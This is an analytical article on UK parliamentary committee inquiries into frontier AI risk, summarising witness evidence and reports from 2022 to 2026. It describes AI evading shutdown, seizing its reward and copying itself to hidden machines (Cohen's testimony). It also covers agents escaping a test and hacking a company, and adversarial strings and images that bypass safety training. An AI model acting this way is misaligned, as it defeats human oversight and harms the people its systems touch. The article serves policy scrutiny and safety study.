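# UK parliamentary committee inquiries into frontier AI and catastrophic risk

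## Select committees and the inquiries they held on frontier AI

A select committee is a cross-party group of members of the UK Parliament who take evidence on a subject, report on it and make recommendations. The government must respond to the recommendations but need not accept them. Elected members of the House of Commons (MPs) sit on some committees, and members of the unelected House of Lords (peers) sit on others. Since 2022, three select committees have examined how Britain should govern artificial intelligence. Each took evidence on whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could cause mass casualties or threaten humanity.

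The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Science Committee) held the first inquiry, on AI governance, from October 2022 to May 2024. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (the Lords committee) began an inquiry into large language models (LLMs) in July 2023 and reported in February 2024. LLMs are AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee) opened its inquiry in October 2026, published a first report five weeks later, and intends to continue the inquiry.

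### How an inquiry runs

The present Commons committees date from 1979. The House appoints most of them to examine the spending, administration and policy of one government department. In 2002 the Liaison Committee, which brings together all the Commons chairs, agreed a list of core tasks for the committees. *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026) announced the Liaison Committee's current review of that list. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business Committee, is leading the review. Lords committees cover subjects instead of departments, and the one discussed here covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries.

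An inquiry starts with terms of reference, the list of questions the committee wants answered, and usually a call for written evidence, which anyone may submit. Hearings follow, mostly in public. For example, the Lords committee's *Large language models* (2023) is the transcript of its inquiry's thirteenth session, held on 28 November 2023. Twelve of the thirteen members questioned Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, and Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official who worked on AI regulation. Clerks number questions consecutively across an inquiry's hearings, and this session covered questions 130 to 145.

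The numbering lets readers trace claims in the reports to their sources. A footnote such as "Q 3" refers to one witness's answer to one question, and a code such as "LLM0081" refers to one written submission. Committees run no experiments of their own, so their factual statements about what AI can do normally rest on testimony or published documents, which the footnotes identify.

Committees do much of their work by letter. For the inquiry into large language models, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Lords committee, wrote to ten regulators on 14 September 2023, and all ten replied in October. They ranged from the communications regulator Ofcom to the agency that licenses medicines. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the official list of the inquiry's papers, includes her letters.

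Once the members have agreed a text, they publish it as a report. The government then has two months to respond. The Joint Committee on Human Rights prints this deadline at the start of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its report on a related subject. Ministers often miss it. The Science Committee published a report on regional innovation on 13 March 2026 and received the reply eleven weeks later, on 28 May, according to *Flying Blind* (2026), the special report in which it printed the reply. The Lords committee published its LLM report on 2 February 2024, and the government's response appeared on 2 May. A debate sometimes follows. Peers debated the LLM report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after publication. The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) gives some idea of the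 resources behind such work, since it includes thanks to a single specialist adviser and a small staff. The report names three staff members.

The standing orders of the House, its rulebook, let Commons committees send for people and papers, but a committee cannot change the law, direct a minister or make a company open its model for testing. The power to send for people and papers has little force against a firm based abroad, and the Business Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its first report on AI safety, that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The committee therefore invited four companies to appear, publishing its letters in September 2026 under the heading *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), and all four sent representatives.

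Select committees influence ministers mainly through publicity. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about an incident in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of a test and hacked another company. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish his answer. Such exchanges can yield very little. When Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

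### The events around the inquiries

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2022 | The Science Committee opens its inquiry into AI governance |
| 30 November 2022 | The US company OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| 29 March 2023 | The government publishes a white paper (a statement of proposed policy) on AI regulation |
| 30 May 2023 | AI researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |
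| 7 July 2023 | The Lords committee opens its inquiry into LLMs |
| 31 August 2023 | The Science Committee publishes its interim report |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 2 February 2024 | The Lords committee publishes its report |
| 28 May 2024 | The Science Committee publishes its final report |
| 4 July 2024 | Labour, led by Keir Starmer, defeats Sunak's Conservatives in the general election |
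| July 2026 | Andy Burnham replaces Starmer as prime minister and reorganises the departments |
| 13 October 2026 | The Business Committee holds the first hearing of its inquiry |
| 18 November 2026 | The Business Committee publishes its first report |

The white paper gave both 2023 inquiries a government policy to examine. It set out five principles and left existing regulators to apply them, at first without any new law. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the extinction statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. After that, a parliamentary committee could hardly treat the risk as a fringe concern, though the signatures were evidence only of what people in the field believed, not of how AI might cause extinction or how large the risk was.

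Representatives of 28 countries backed a joint declaration at Bletchley, a speaker recalled in a January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sunak's government also launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test new models before and after release. It was the first state body in the world to work on the safety of advanced AI, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Starmer government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

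### Three sets of starting questions

The Science Committee launched its inquiry six weeks before ChatGPT was released. It asked how AI was affecting different parts of society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and what to make of the government's plans. By the summer of 2023, the committee had published over 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses. It issued an interim report because, in its view, the pace of development had made the debate less theoretical.

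The Science Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), covered AI broadly. Greg Clark, a Conservative former minister, chaired a committee of six Conservatives, four Labour members and one from the Scottish National Party. The report discussed medicine and education at length, then listed twelve challenges for policymakers, starting with bias and ending with the "existential challenge", which took up no more than two pages. The list may not be in order of importance, but a general inquiry into AI was always going to spend little of its time on human extinction.

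In August 2023, the members warned readers not to imagine sentient machines that could improve themselves and make independent decisions. They wrote that AI was like other technologies, in that people instruct a tool and use its output. That was a fair description of a chatbot, but three years later *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to the Commons, described agents that worked for hours or days with little human involvement and decided for themselves how to do a task.

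The inquiry ended abruptly, six days after Sunak called an election. UK Parliament's official list of the inquiry's publications, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, gives 28 May 2024 as both the closing date and the date of the final report. The committee had agreed the text of that report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 23 May, and the press notice in Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries* addresses its demands to "the next Government". Select committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves for an election, so the MPs who had spent nineteen months on the subject could not follow it up as a committee.

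The Lords committee deliberately chose a narrower subject. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes LLMs as a "comparatively contained case study" of the wider issues. The committee said it had tried to build on earlier work instead of repeating it, and it looked three years ahead. Its members heard 41 expert witnesses, read over 900 pages of written evidence, met small businesses, and visited Google and the company that commercialises research from University College London. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was their specialist adviser.

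The three-year horizon, which ends in early 2027, made the committee's judgements about risk testable, which is rare in this field, but it mostly excluded dangers expected in, say, ten years. Because the inquiry focused on LLMs, it dealt mainly with systems that produce text, and the committee mentioned an autonomous assistant working across several services only as speculation. Agents of that general kind caused the incidents of summer 2026, well within the three years. The committee's remit, which covers the media and creative industries, also influenced the report. The committee gave copyright its own chapter and existential risk a few pages in the chapter on risk.

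The Business Committee first approached frontier AI through its work on the economy. Under its former name, the Business and Trade Committee, it spent part of 2026 examining AI and jobs. The transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) shows the committee questioning three ministers, including Narayan, at that inquiry's last panel on 8 July. When the committee wrote to the four AI companies in September, after the summer's incidents, it still described the planned hearing as part of its work on economic strategy. By the end of the hearing, it had become the start of a separate, long-term inquiry.

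The committee gave its reasons in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), citing whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings from senior security figures. On 13 October it heard three panels in turn: former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why they had left; representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, who answered them; and AISI with senior civil servants.

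The inquiry is designed differently from the earlier ones. The committee issued no general call for evidence at the start. It plans a series of narrower calls, each tied to a piece of work, and says it will return to questions that ministers or companies leave unanswered. Its members are seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. They agreed their first report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing. In it they drew on the earlier work on jobs and identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. On the day it was published, they asked for evidence on a possible global convention on AI safety, which they want the UK to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

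The inquiry's speed limited what it could establish. In September the committee asked, among other things, whether the law should require safety testing before release, whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and how to stop competition from eroding safety. In asking these questions, the committee had already accepted that the danger was serious enough to need rules. The answers can show where companies disagree about regulation and where the government has no plan. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, a question for which the Lords committee had at least tried to give a timeframe.

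Burnham took up the subject within two weeks of the report. Byrne questioned him about AI at the Liaison Committee on 30 November and posted the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The prime minister said he wanted the day to start "a new conversation about AI" and read aloud from a letter AISI had just sent him. His own letter to the chairs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), came out that evening.

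### What the 2026 reorganisation did to the committees

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held most of the government's responsibilities for AI until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Burnham, abolished it. According to the Cabinet Office's official summary, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister; science and innovation to an enlarged business department; and online safety to the culture department. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government, and that experts were divided over the result.

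The Science Committee thus lost the department it oversaw. On 15 September 2026 it held a hearing, *Machinery of government changes* (2026), to ask six outside witnesses what the split would mean. The committee's papers under the same title include a letter from three senior ministers defending or explaining their new briefs. By then the Commons was also rewriting the committee's remit. Research Agenda reported in *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) that new standing orders turned it into the Science and Technology Committee and cut its formal remit to the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Oversight of the enlarged business department, including its science budget, passed to the Business Committee.

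This is formally a steep demotion, but it may matter less in practice, because the committee had the same small remit before ministers created DSIT in 2023 and opened its AI inquiry under that remit in October 2022. Onwurah remains chair. In October 2026 the committee published the results of a public call for topics, *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026), and concern about AI was among the main themes in more than 300 responses.

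Neither of the two Commons committees that have done the most work on frontier AI has AISI within its written remit. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, while the Business Committee's formal remit covers the business department and its associated bodies. However, Narayan has roles in both departments, and AISI did give evidence on 13 October.

### Present harms, catastrophic risk and existential risk

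Witnesses and members used several terms for what might go wrong, and much of their disagreement depended on which term a speaker had in mind.

Present harms are those already occurring or expected soon, such as bias, fraud, disinformation and sexual abuse imagery. Rough gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities because the data used to build it under-represented them.

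A catastrophic risk is the chance of a disaster on a national scale. The Lords committee used the scale in the National Risk Register, the government's published assessment of possible emergencies, where a catastrophic event is one that causes more than 1,000 deaths. An event can count even if the AI does not act by itself, for example if a terrorist uses a model to help design a virus that kills that many people.

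The Lords committee uses "existential risk" to mean a global threat to human life. The usual argument that AI poses such a risk is that people could lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer direct, correct or stop it. Rough sets out the version that MPs are most likely to meet, in which developers build a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans, that does not share human values and acts in ways that threaten humanity's survival. People still dispute whether such a system is possible, and whether anyone could control it.

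These categories overlap. "Present" describes when a harm arrives, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how large it is, so a cyberattack next month could be both a present harm and a catastrophe. The Science Committee's twelve challenges had no separate entry for a disaster that kills thousands but that humanity survives, which made it easy to conflate such a disaster with extinction. The Lords committee separated the two and reached different conclusions about each. In November 2026 the Business Committee still listed the lack of agreed definitions of harm, and of thresholds for acceptable risk, first among its ten gaps.

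## What academic researchers told the committees

Academic scientists gave the two earlier inquiries some of their most alarming and some of their most sceptical evidence about AI. Most of it was argument about how a catastrophe could happen or why the scientists doubted it would. When they disagreed, they often had different systems in mind. Several also worked for companies or think tanks, and one was chief scientist of a firm that sells LLMs.

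### Osborne and Cohen on reward and control

The Science Committee held its first public hearing on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The first witnesses were Maike Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who had co-founded the AI company Mind Foundry, and Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student in engineering science. The clerks recorded Osborne as Michael, but her college uses the name Maike (Exeter College, Oxford, *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI*). The two researchers' written evidence had used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk", and the MPs wanted to know how seriously to take them.

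Osborne began by explaining that even ordinary AI software pursues the goal people give it, which may not be the goal they had in mind. Osborne gave the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine. It rescued another child and got another steak. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and investigators found that it was pushing them in. Osborne told the story in answer to a question about bias in machine learning, without mentioning extinction.

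Cohen applied the same idea to superhuman AI, by which he meant a system better than people at almost any task. He said developers train AI for long-term tasks much as people train animals, by rewarding the behaviour they want. A dog will do what its trainer wants for treats, unless it finds the treat cupboard, and a bear in the woods would probably take the treats by force. By the same reasoning, a weak AI system can get its reward only by doing what people ask, but one powerful enough to seize control of the reward would do better that way. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping control, leaving none for people. On this account, the system could kill everyone without being hostile to them.

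If the argument is right, good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave, since the same training would produce different behaviour once the system had the power to interfere. Cohen therefore told the MPs that tests would not help much against a truly catastrophic failure. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member, asked whether people could just switch the system off. Cohen agreed that they could in 2023. But he said a system much cleverer than its operators would not alarm them until they could no longer switch it off, and might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and moved on.

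Osborne's own evidence supported a better objection, because he had told the committee not to read too much into games, where the rules are explicit, data is plentiful and the player can usually see the whole board. Cohen then conceded that the hardest step to accept was that AI could outwit people in world politics as it already did in simple games, but he argued that nothing in principle stands in the way. Human beings prove that intelligence is possible, he said, just as birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was. That is a good reason to think superhuman AI is possible, but it doesn't show how soon it might come. Cohen also assumed that a trained system would pursue the reward itself, and none of the MPs asked why it should.

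Cohen thought the danger lay in agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. He saw less danger in systems that only predict, and thought a system that imitates a person would be no more likely to take over the world than that person. He wanted regulators to drop the word "AI", which nobody could define, and restrict long-term planning agents specifically, leaving most of the economic value untouched.

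Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said and called the bleak scenario realistic. Osborne said AI developers were trying to reproduce the quality that had let humans transform the earth, and if they succeeded, the result could endanger people as people had endangered the dodo. But Osborne also told the committee that existing AI systems were very far from human-level intelligence, and gave the example that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with only scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do.

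Osborne's views on the weakness of current systems and on the bleak scenario are compatible, because they concern different dates. Osborne thought AI at least as capable as people might arrive this century but saw no immediate prospect of it. Cohen expected superhuman AI to be at least several years away, with a small chance that it would arrive within five years, and allowed that it might take another 60. In its interim report, the Science Committee quoted Osborne on the weakness of current systems in its chapter on capability and on the bleak scenario 18 pages later, so someone who reads only one of these passages could take Osborne for either a sceptic or an alarmist.

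### The button on Mars and nuclear arms control

Aaron Bell, another Conservative, doubted that regulation could work, because it would have to be global and no country would have to obey it. Cohen replied with a thought experiment about a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but kills everyone when pressed. If everyone understood what the button did, Cohen argued, nobody would race to reach it. Osborne said countries had been fairly good at regulating the use of nuclear weapons for several decades, and could perhaps govern advanced AI in a similar way if they came to see it as comparably dangerous.

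Cohen's logic holds for the button he described. Any government that understood that pressing it meant certain death would leave it alone whatever its rivals did, so nobody would need inspectors. But suppose two governments each believe that the button has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives dominance to whoever presses it first. A government that expects its rival to press gains nothing by waiting, because it faces the same risk and gives up the prize. If it trusts its rival to wait, it will wait too, provided it considers extinction more than nine times as bad as dominance is good. So both may prefer that nobody press the button and still race to press it, because neither can see what the other is doing. To avoid the race, they would need a way to check each other's restraint as well as a shared view of the danger.

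Cohen's own evidence suggested that even the shared view would be hard to reach. He told the committee that the world might still look much as it did in 2023 only months before superhuman AI arrived. If tests cannot reveal the danger either, governments would have to agree on the strength of a theoretical argument, despite a strong commercial incentive not to. Osborne, who described that incentive at the same hearing, believed that the United States and China were already in an arms race, as were the technology firms. She noted that Google had said publicly that competition from OpenAI would lead it to reconsider how much risk it accepted, and she advised playing for time.

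Verifying compliance with AI restrictions looks even harder. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors, enriched uranium and missiles. Cohen wanted to restrict a type of algorithm, and a company could run a forbidden algorithm in the same data centre as a permitted one. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported a discussion in which participants drew further contrasts. They said that states developed nuclear technology and kept tight control of it, whereas private companies drive AI research for commercial ends, and no international mechanism yet governs it. They also thought the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons were certain and comparatively well understood. Cohen's argument requires a similar understanding of AI's risks, which is lacking.

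The nuclear precedent is also less comforting than it sounds, because Osborne claimed success only in regulating the *use* of the weapons. The nuclear powers raced to build tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed to serious reductions. They could race first and disarm later because warheads can sit unused. If Cohen is right about superhuman AI, the first finished system might itself be the disaster, in which case a treaty after the race would be too late.

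The Science Committee relied on both witnesses in its interim report, but it overstated Osborne's evidence by turning a "perhaps" into a suggestion that the nuclear framework offered a template. It quoted Cohen's passage about the button in full, but its pages on the existential challenge left out his argument about rewards, which was his reason for thinking that the button would kill anyone. The committee added a caveat, taken from a news article, that agreeing on the risks and setting up inspections like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge. It also cited Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, who had told another Lords committee that he did not expect AI to change military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had.

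### Whittlestone and Moulange on weapons, escalation and deterrence

Other evidence to the Science Committee was about how AI could make existing weapons more dangerous. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, wrote a joint submission with Richard Moulange, a researcher at Cambridge. According to the committee's one-sentence summary, they warned that AI could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, cause a conflict to escalate without anyone intending it, or undermine nuclear deterrence.

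Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back from a surprise attack because it expects the victim to keep enough weapons to strike back. The Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) lists several ways AI could undermine deterrence. AI could weaken a state's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike, for instance if an enemy could use AI to find its submarines. It could also expose command systems to cyberattack and make false alarms in early-warning systems more likely. A false alarm is most dangerous when AI has also sped up military decisions, because commanders then have less time to find the mistake.

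A person could misuse a model to make a weapon, or officers could trust a faulty warning, without the AI being superhuman or escaping human control. That makes these scenarios easier to investigate than Cohen's. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous procedure, and armed forces can rehearse a crisis. The members nevertheless placed the scenarios under the "existential challenge", beside a quotation about godlike AI, where a reader could easily take them for part of the same speculation.

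Whittlestone and Moulange's proposals were milder than Cohen's, and they did not ask Parliament to ban a class of algorithm. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the think tank CLTR summarised the proposals as more expertise around the regulators to find and close gaps, international work on shared risks, and a willingness to consider broader rules, made in advance, as AI grew more capable. Ministers could have acted on much of this advice without settling whether superhuman AI was possible.

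### Russell and Blunsom at question 22

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence on risk on 19 September 2023. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day includes the clearest exchange between academics in either inquiry. Baroness Stowell asked whether LLMs posed limited or existential risks. She first asked Phil Blunsom, a professor of computer science at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells LLMs, and then Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley.

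Blunsom thought LLMs posed limited risks that could still be serious for the people affected. He listed disinformation, crime and threats to national security. He saw no strong existential risk from LLMs that would justify a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

Russell did not think LLMs as they then existed were on the direct path to superintelligence. But he called them "a piece of the puzzle", and he expected researchers to take a very big step towards superintelligence once they understood where the piece fitted. He said the models chiefly lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would seem to need to overcome human resistance. He said many research groups were making rapid progress on this. Some of his colleagues thought the world might have as little as five years to decide what to do. Russell was more conservative,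 but he could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

Blunsom and Russell disagreed less than might be expected from the question, because Blunsom was judging a product on the market and Russell was judging where the research might lead. Blunsom's answer was more useful for the committee's three-year horizon, though a committee asking about AI over 20 years would have learned more from Russell's.

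When Stowell asked Russell what else the puzzle contained, he explained why planning was hard for machines. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, looks 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond would see less than a tenth of a second into the future if it looked 60 or 70 steps ahead. People plan in layers, deciding first to attend a meeting at the House of Lords and only later which foot to move first. Russell said that nobody really knew how to make a machine do this in the real world. He thought that solving the problem would make AI far more useful and far more dangerous.

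Russell had given the committee a claim it could check. The agents described in Narayan's 2026 statement to the Commons could already carry out long tasks by themselves, so at least part of what he had found missing now existed. This does not prove that such agents could outmanoeuvre people trying to stop them, but it does mean that nobody can safely reuse the 2023 reassurances about LLMs without asking whether they still apply.

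Russell's account of training also complicates Cohen's division between safe imitators and dangerous planners. Russell said that after an LLM has learned from text, it goes through reinforcement learning, in which a trainer in effect says "Bad dog" until the model stops giving forbidden answers. This is training by reward, the method that worried Cohen. The model gets feedback on each answer and needs no long-term plan at that stage, but developers can apply the same method to longer tasks.

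Russell also described a possible disaster that did not involve superintelligence. Researchers had shown in experiments that fairly simple learning algorithms, placed in a market, would learn to keep prices high together without communicating. He suggested that systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might similarly push public opinion in a harmful direction, perhaps making the West and China more hostile until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths told Russell that he had said all this with a smile and that it "frightened the life out of me". The war scenario was conjecture, and Russell gave no evidence of how large the effect on opinion might be.

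Bean, Kirk and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute agreed with Blunsom. In *written evidence (LLM0074)*, they told the committee that current AI was "meaningfully different" from anything that could threaten humanity. They preferred to focus on concrete risks, such as fraud and harassment, unless further advances made that threat more plausible, and said that a model did not have to be superintelligent to do widespread harm.

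The six researchers qualified that position with the word "unless", but did not specify which advances would change their minds. Elsewhere in the submission they predicted steady progress over three years in getting LLMs to complete tasks autonomously, and accepted that nobody could rule out a dramatic breakthrough. They also noted that training on human feedback had been shown to increase power-seeking behaviour in models, which is relevant to a loss of control. The Lords committee credited the submission to the institute in its footnotes, although the researchers had explained that it did not necessarily represent the institute's position.

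### Safe AI and the lessons of aviation

Russell's strongest evidence concerned the safeguards on existing models. His research group and others had found that placing a particular string of meaningless text before a question could bypass a model's safety training. A picture of the Eiffel Tower with invisible changes could also make a model answer any question, including those its developers had trained it to refuse. He blamed the general approach of trying to make AI systems safe after building them, and said developers should have been trying to build safe systems from the start.

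Russell compared this with nuclear power, where an operator must show the regulator that a design will fail no more than about once in 10 million years before anyone may build the plant. He did not believe that an LLM developer could guarantee even that its system would not copy itself. He therefore proposed red lines, meaning forbidden behaviours that would bar a model from release if found in testing and trigger a recall if found afterwards. His examples were copying itself, breaking into another computer system, disclosing national secrets and advising terrorists on biological weapons. The agents described in Onwurah's letter of September 2026 crossed one of these lines when they hacked another company.

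John McDermid, professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 8 November 2023 what proof of safety might look like (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Testing before release, he said, was "necessary but far from sufficient", because an LLM can behave in too many ways to test them all. Safety engineers also write a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice grew out of serious accidents such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea.

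The restriction to a particular use matters because, as McDermid pointed out, a model that gives good advice on treating sepsis in adults may give bad advice on a children's ward. An LLM that people can use for almost anything does not fit easily into a method that starts from the system's intended use. He also said that most of the dangerous systems he had seen were dangerous from the first concept, so aerospace engineers now examine a proposal before anyone builds it, asking whether they will be able to assess the finished product as well as make it.

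Aircraft designers try to ensure that no single failure can cause an accident. They have several components do the same job in different ways and compare the results. McDermid thought AI developers could do something similar but said that few had explored it. One obstacle is that two LLMs trained on much the same text may make the same mistake. Russell had made the related point that a software flaw appears in every copy, whereas seagulls flying into one aircraft's engine don't make the same accident happen around the world.

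McDermid saw the widest gap in diagnosis. He was one of the people asked to investigate the 2014 failure of Britain's air traffic control system. The designers found the fault in 45 minutes because they had built the software so that engineers could analyse it. Had they just switched it back on, it would have failed again in the same way. McDermid told the peers that he did not know how to diagnose an LLM in this way and did not think anyone did. Publishing a model's internal numbers would not solve the problem, since he would learn nothing from looking at two billion of them.

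He did not conclude that governments should stop AI development. He thought regulators might let a company release a product and watch what happens if mistakes are easy to spot and the company can put them right with compensation, but he wanted approval before release where people could die. He also wanted Britain to act without waiting for international bodies, which he considered too slow. Acting alone avoids the diplomatic problem in Cohen's button, because one country can license what companies sell within its borders, but it offers little protection against a disaster that begins abroad.

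### Choosing and weighing the witnesses

McDermid and Russell could draw on failures that had already happened, but no such record exists for human extinction. Bean and colleagues defined risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with its impact. The academics described the impact of extinction vividly but had no observed frequency from which to calculate its likelihood. When Cohen called the chance of superhuman AI within five years small, he was giving an informed opinion about its arrival, not estimating the chance of extinction.

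Osborne reminded the MPs that expert opinion on AI has a mixed record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had predicted that radiologists would be out of work within six years, but they still had jobs. Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars within a year for about seven years. Language models, however, had progressed beyond what experts thought possible. A committee cannot correct for such errors by taking a position midway between its witnesses, because it does not know whether they are overestimating or underestimating progress.

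Questioning can bring out the steps of an argument and show where informed people disagree, but this depends on who takes part. The Science Committee heard Osborne and Cohen together, although they were research partners who had submitted evidence jointly, and the sceptical questions came from politicians. Bell compared the fear of AI with the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at CERN and stopped worrying, but had looked closely at AI and become more certain. No scientist on the panel was likely to contradict him. The Lords committee heard Russell alongside Blunsom, so its members could hear that academics who had looked closely at AI did not all agree.

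Clerks and members invite witnesses who are prominent, available and likely to be clear, so neither panel represents academic opinion as a whole. Some names also recur. Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at Southampton, appears in both the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 22 February and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 17 October. The peers also drew on the MPs' interim report. Agreement between the two committees may therefore partly reflect shared sources.

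Witnesses' interests matter too, and the Lords committee warned in its report that some organisations might gain from exaggerating or downplaying risk. Blunsom's employer sold the products he considered a limited risk. Whittlestone worked for a think tank concerned with extreme risks, and McDermid chaired a company, Rapita Systems, that sells tools for checking safety-critical software. These interests don't make the witnesses wrong, and anyone can check Cohen's reasoning about rewards or repeat Russell's experiments on safeguards without trusting the person who presented them. Blunsom gave little argument for his brief judgement that LLMs posed no strong existential risk, so its weight depended much more on his expertise and independence.

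## What AI companies and their former employees told the committees

The companies mostly sent policy staff, whose job is to put their employer's case to governments. Blunsom, a professor and a company's chief scientist, was an exception. The company witnesses could tell the committees things outsiders did not know, such as how their companies tested models before release, but they also had products to protect. The former OpenAI researchers who appeared before the Business Committee in October 2026 could speak more freely, but they had left the company about two years earlier.

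### What the companies wanted in 2023

Microsoft, Google and DeepMind gave evidence to the Science Committee. Google and DeepMind, which already had the same parent company, merged their AI research as Google DeepMind in April 2023. The Lords committee then took evidence from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian firm that invests in technology companies. The table lists each company's commercial interest and the positions it took that year, in evidence or in public.

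| Company | Commercial interest | On extreme risk | On regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sold access to ChatGPT and the models behind it | Sam Altman, its chief executive, signed the extinction statement | Supported testing by outsiders; Altman asked US senators to license the most capable models |
| Microsoft | Had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and put its models into office software | Its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed the statement | Wanted licences for the most capable models |
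| Google DeepMind | Competed with OpenAI; Google sold cloud computing and search advertising | Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, signed the statement | Favoured rules that vary with the use of AI, and caution over open release |
| Meta | Gave its Llama models away and earned its money from advertising | None of its leaders signed; Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, said the hype had run ahead of the technology | Defended open release |
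| Andreessen Horowitz | Invested in AI start-ups | Called claims of AI risk speculative | Opposed rules that would shield large companies from competition |

The companies that sold closed models mostly took extreme risk seriously and wanted some control over the most capable systems. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, which stood to gain from a more open market, were sceptical of both the risk and the controls. Some of these beliefs are older than the products, which suggests that commercial interest does not fully explain them. In 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, when it had almost nothing to sell. People who thought AI was dangerous may have kept their models closed for that reason and only later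 found that closed models made money. The GPT-2 episode also shows that sincere fears can be wrong, since OpenAI eventually released the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

DeepMind's two public positions in the spring of 2023 were hard to reconcile. In March, its chief operating officer praised the government's white paper, saying the paper's approach would help regulation keep pace with AI. In May, Hassabis signed the extinction statement. The white paper left AI to existing regulators with no new law behind them, an arrangement few people would accept for a danger on the scale of nuclear war. The company may have thought that the white paper suited ordinary uses of AI and that extreme risks needed something else, but the plan also imposed no new duties, which made it easy to praise.

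OpenAI also mixed safety with commerce in its submission to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. It promised "immense, tangible benefits to society", as the committee recorded, and supported red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also told the peers that nobody could train the leading models of the day without copyrighted material, which was both a factual claim about how LLMs work and a warning to Parliament not to tighten copyright law.

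Although the Lords committee distrusted the companies' motives, it relied on their evidence. In its opening chapter it argued that Britain should support responsible innovation instead of stifling it, and cited six submissions, four of them from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. It also warned against giving up commercial advantage to states that do not share British values, citing only Andreessen Horowitz. The warning may well be right, but the committee did not point out that the firm, which invests in American AI companies, would gain if governments believed it.

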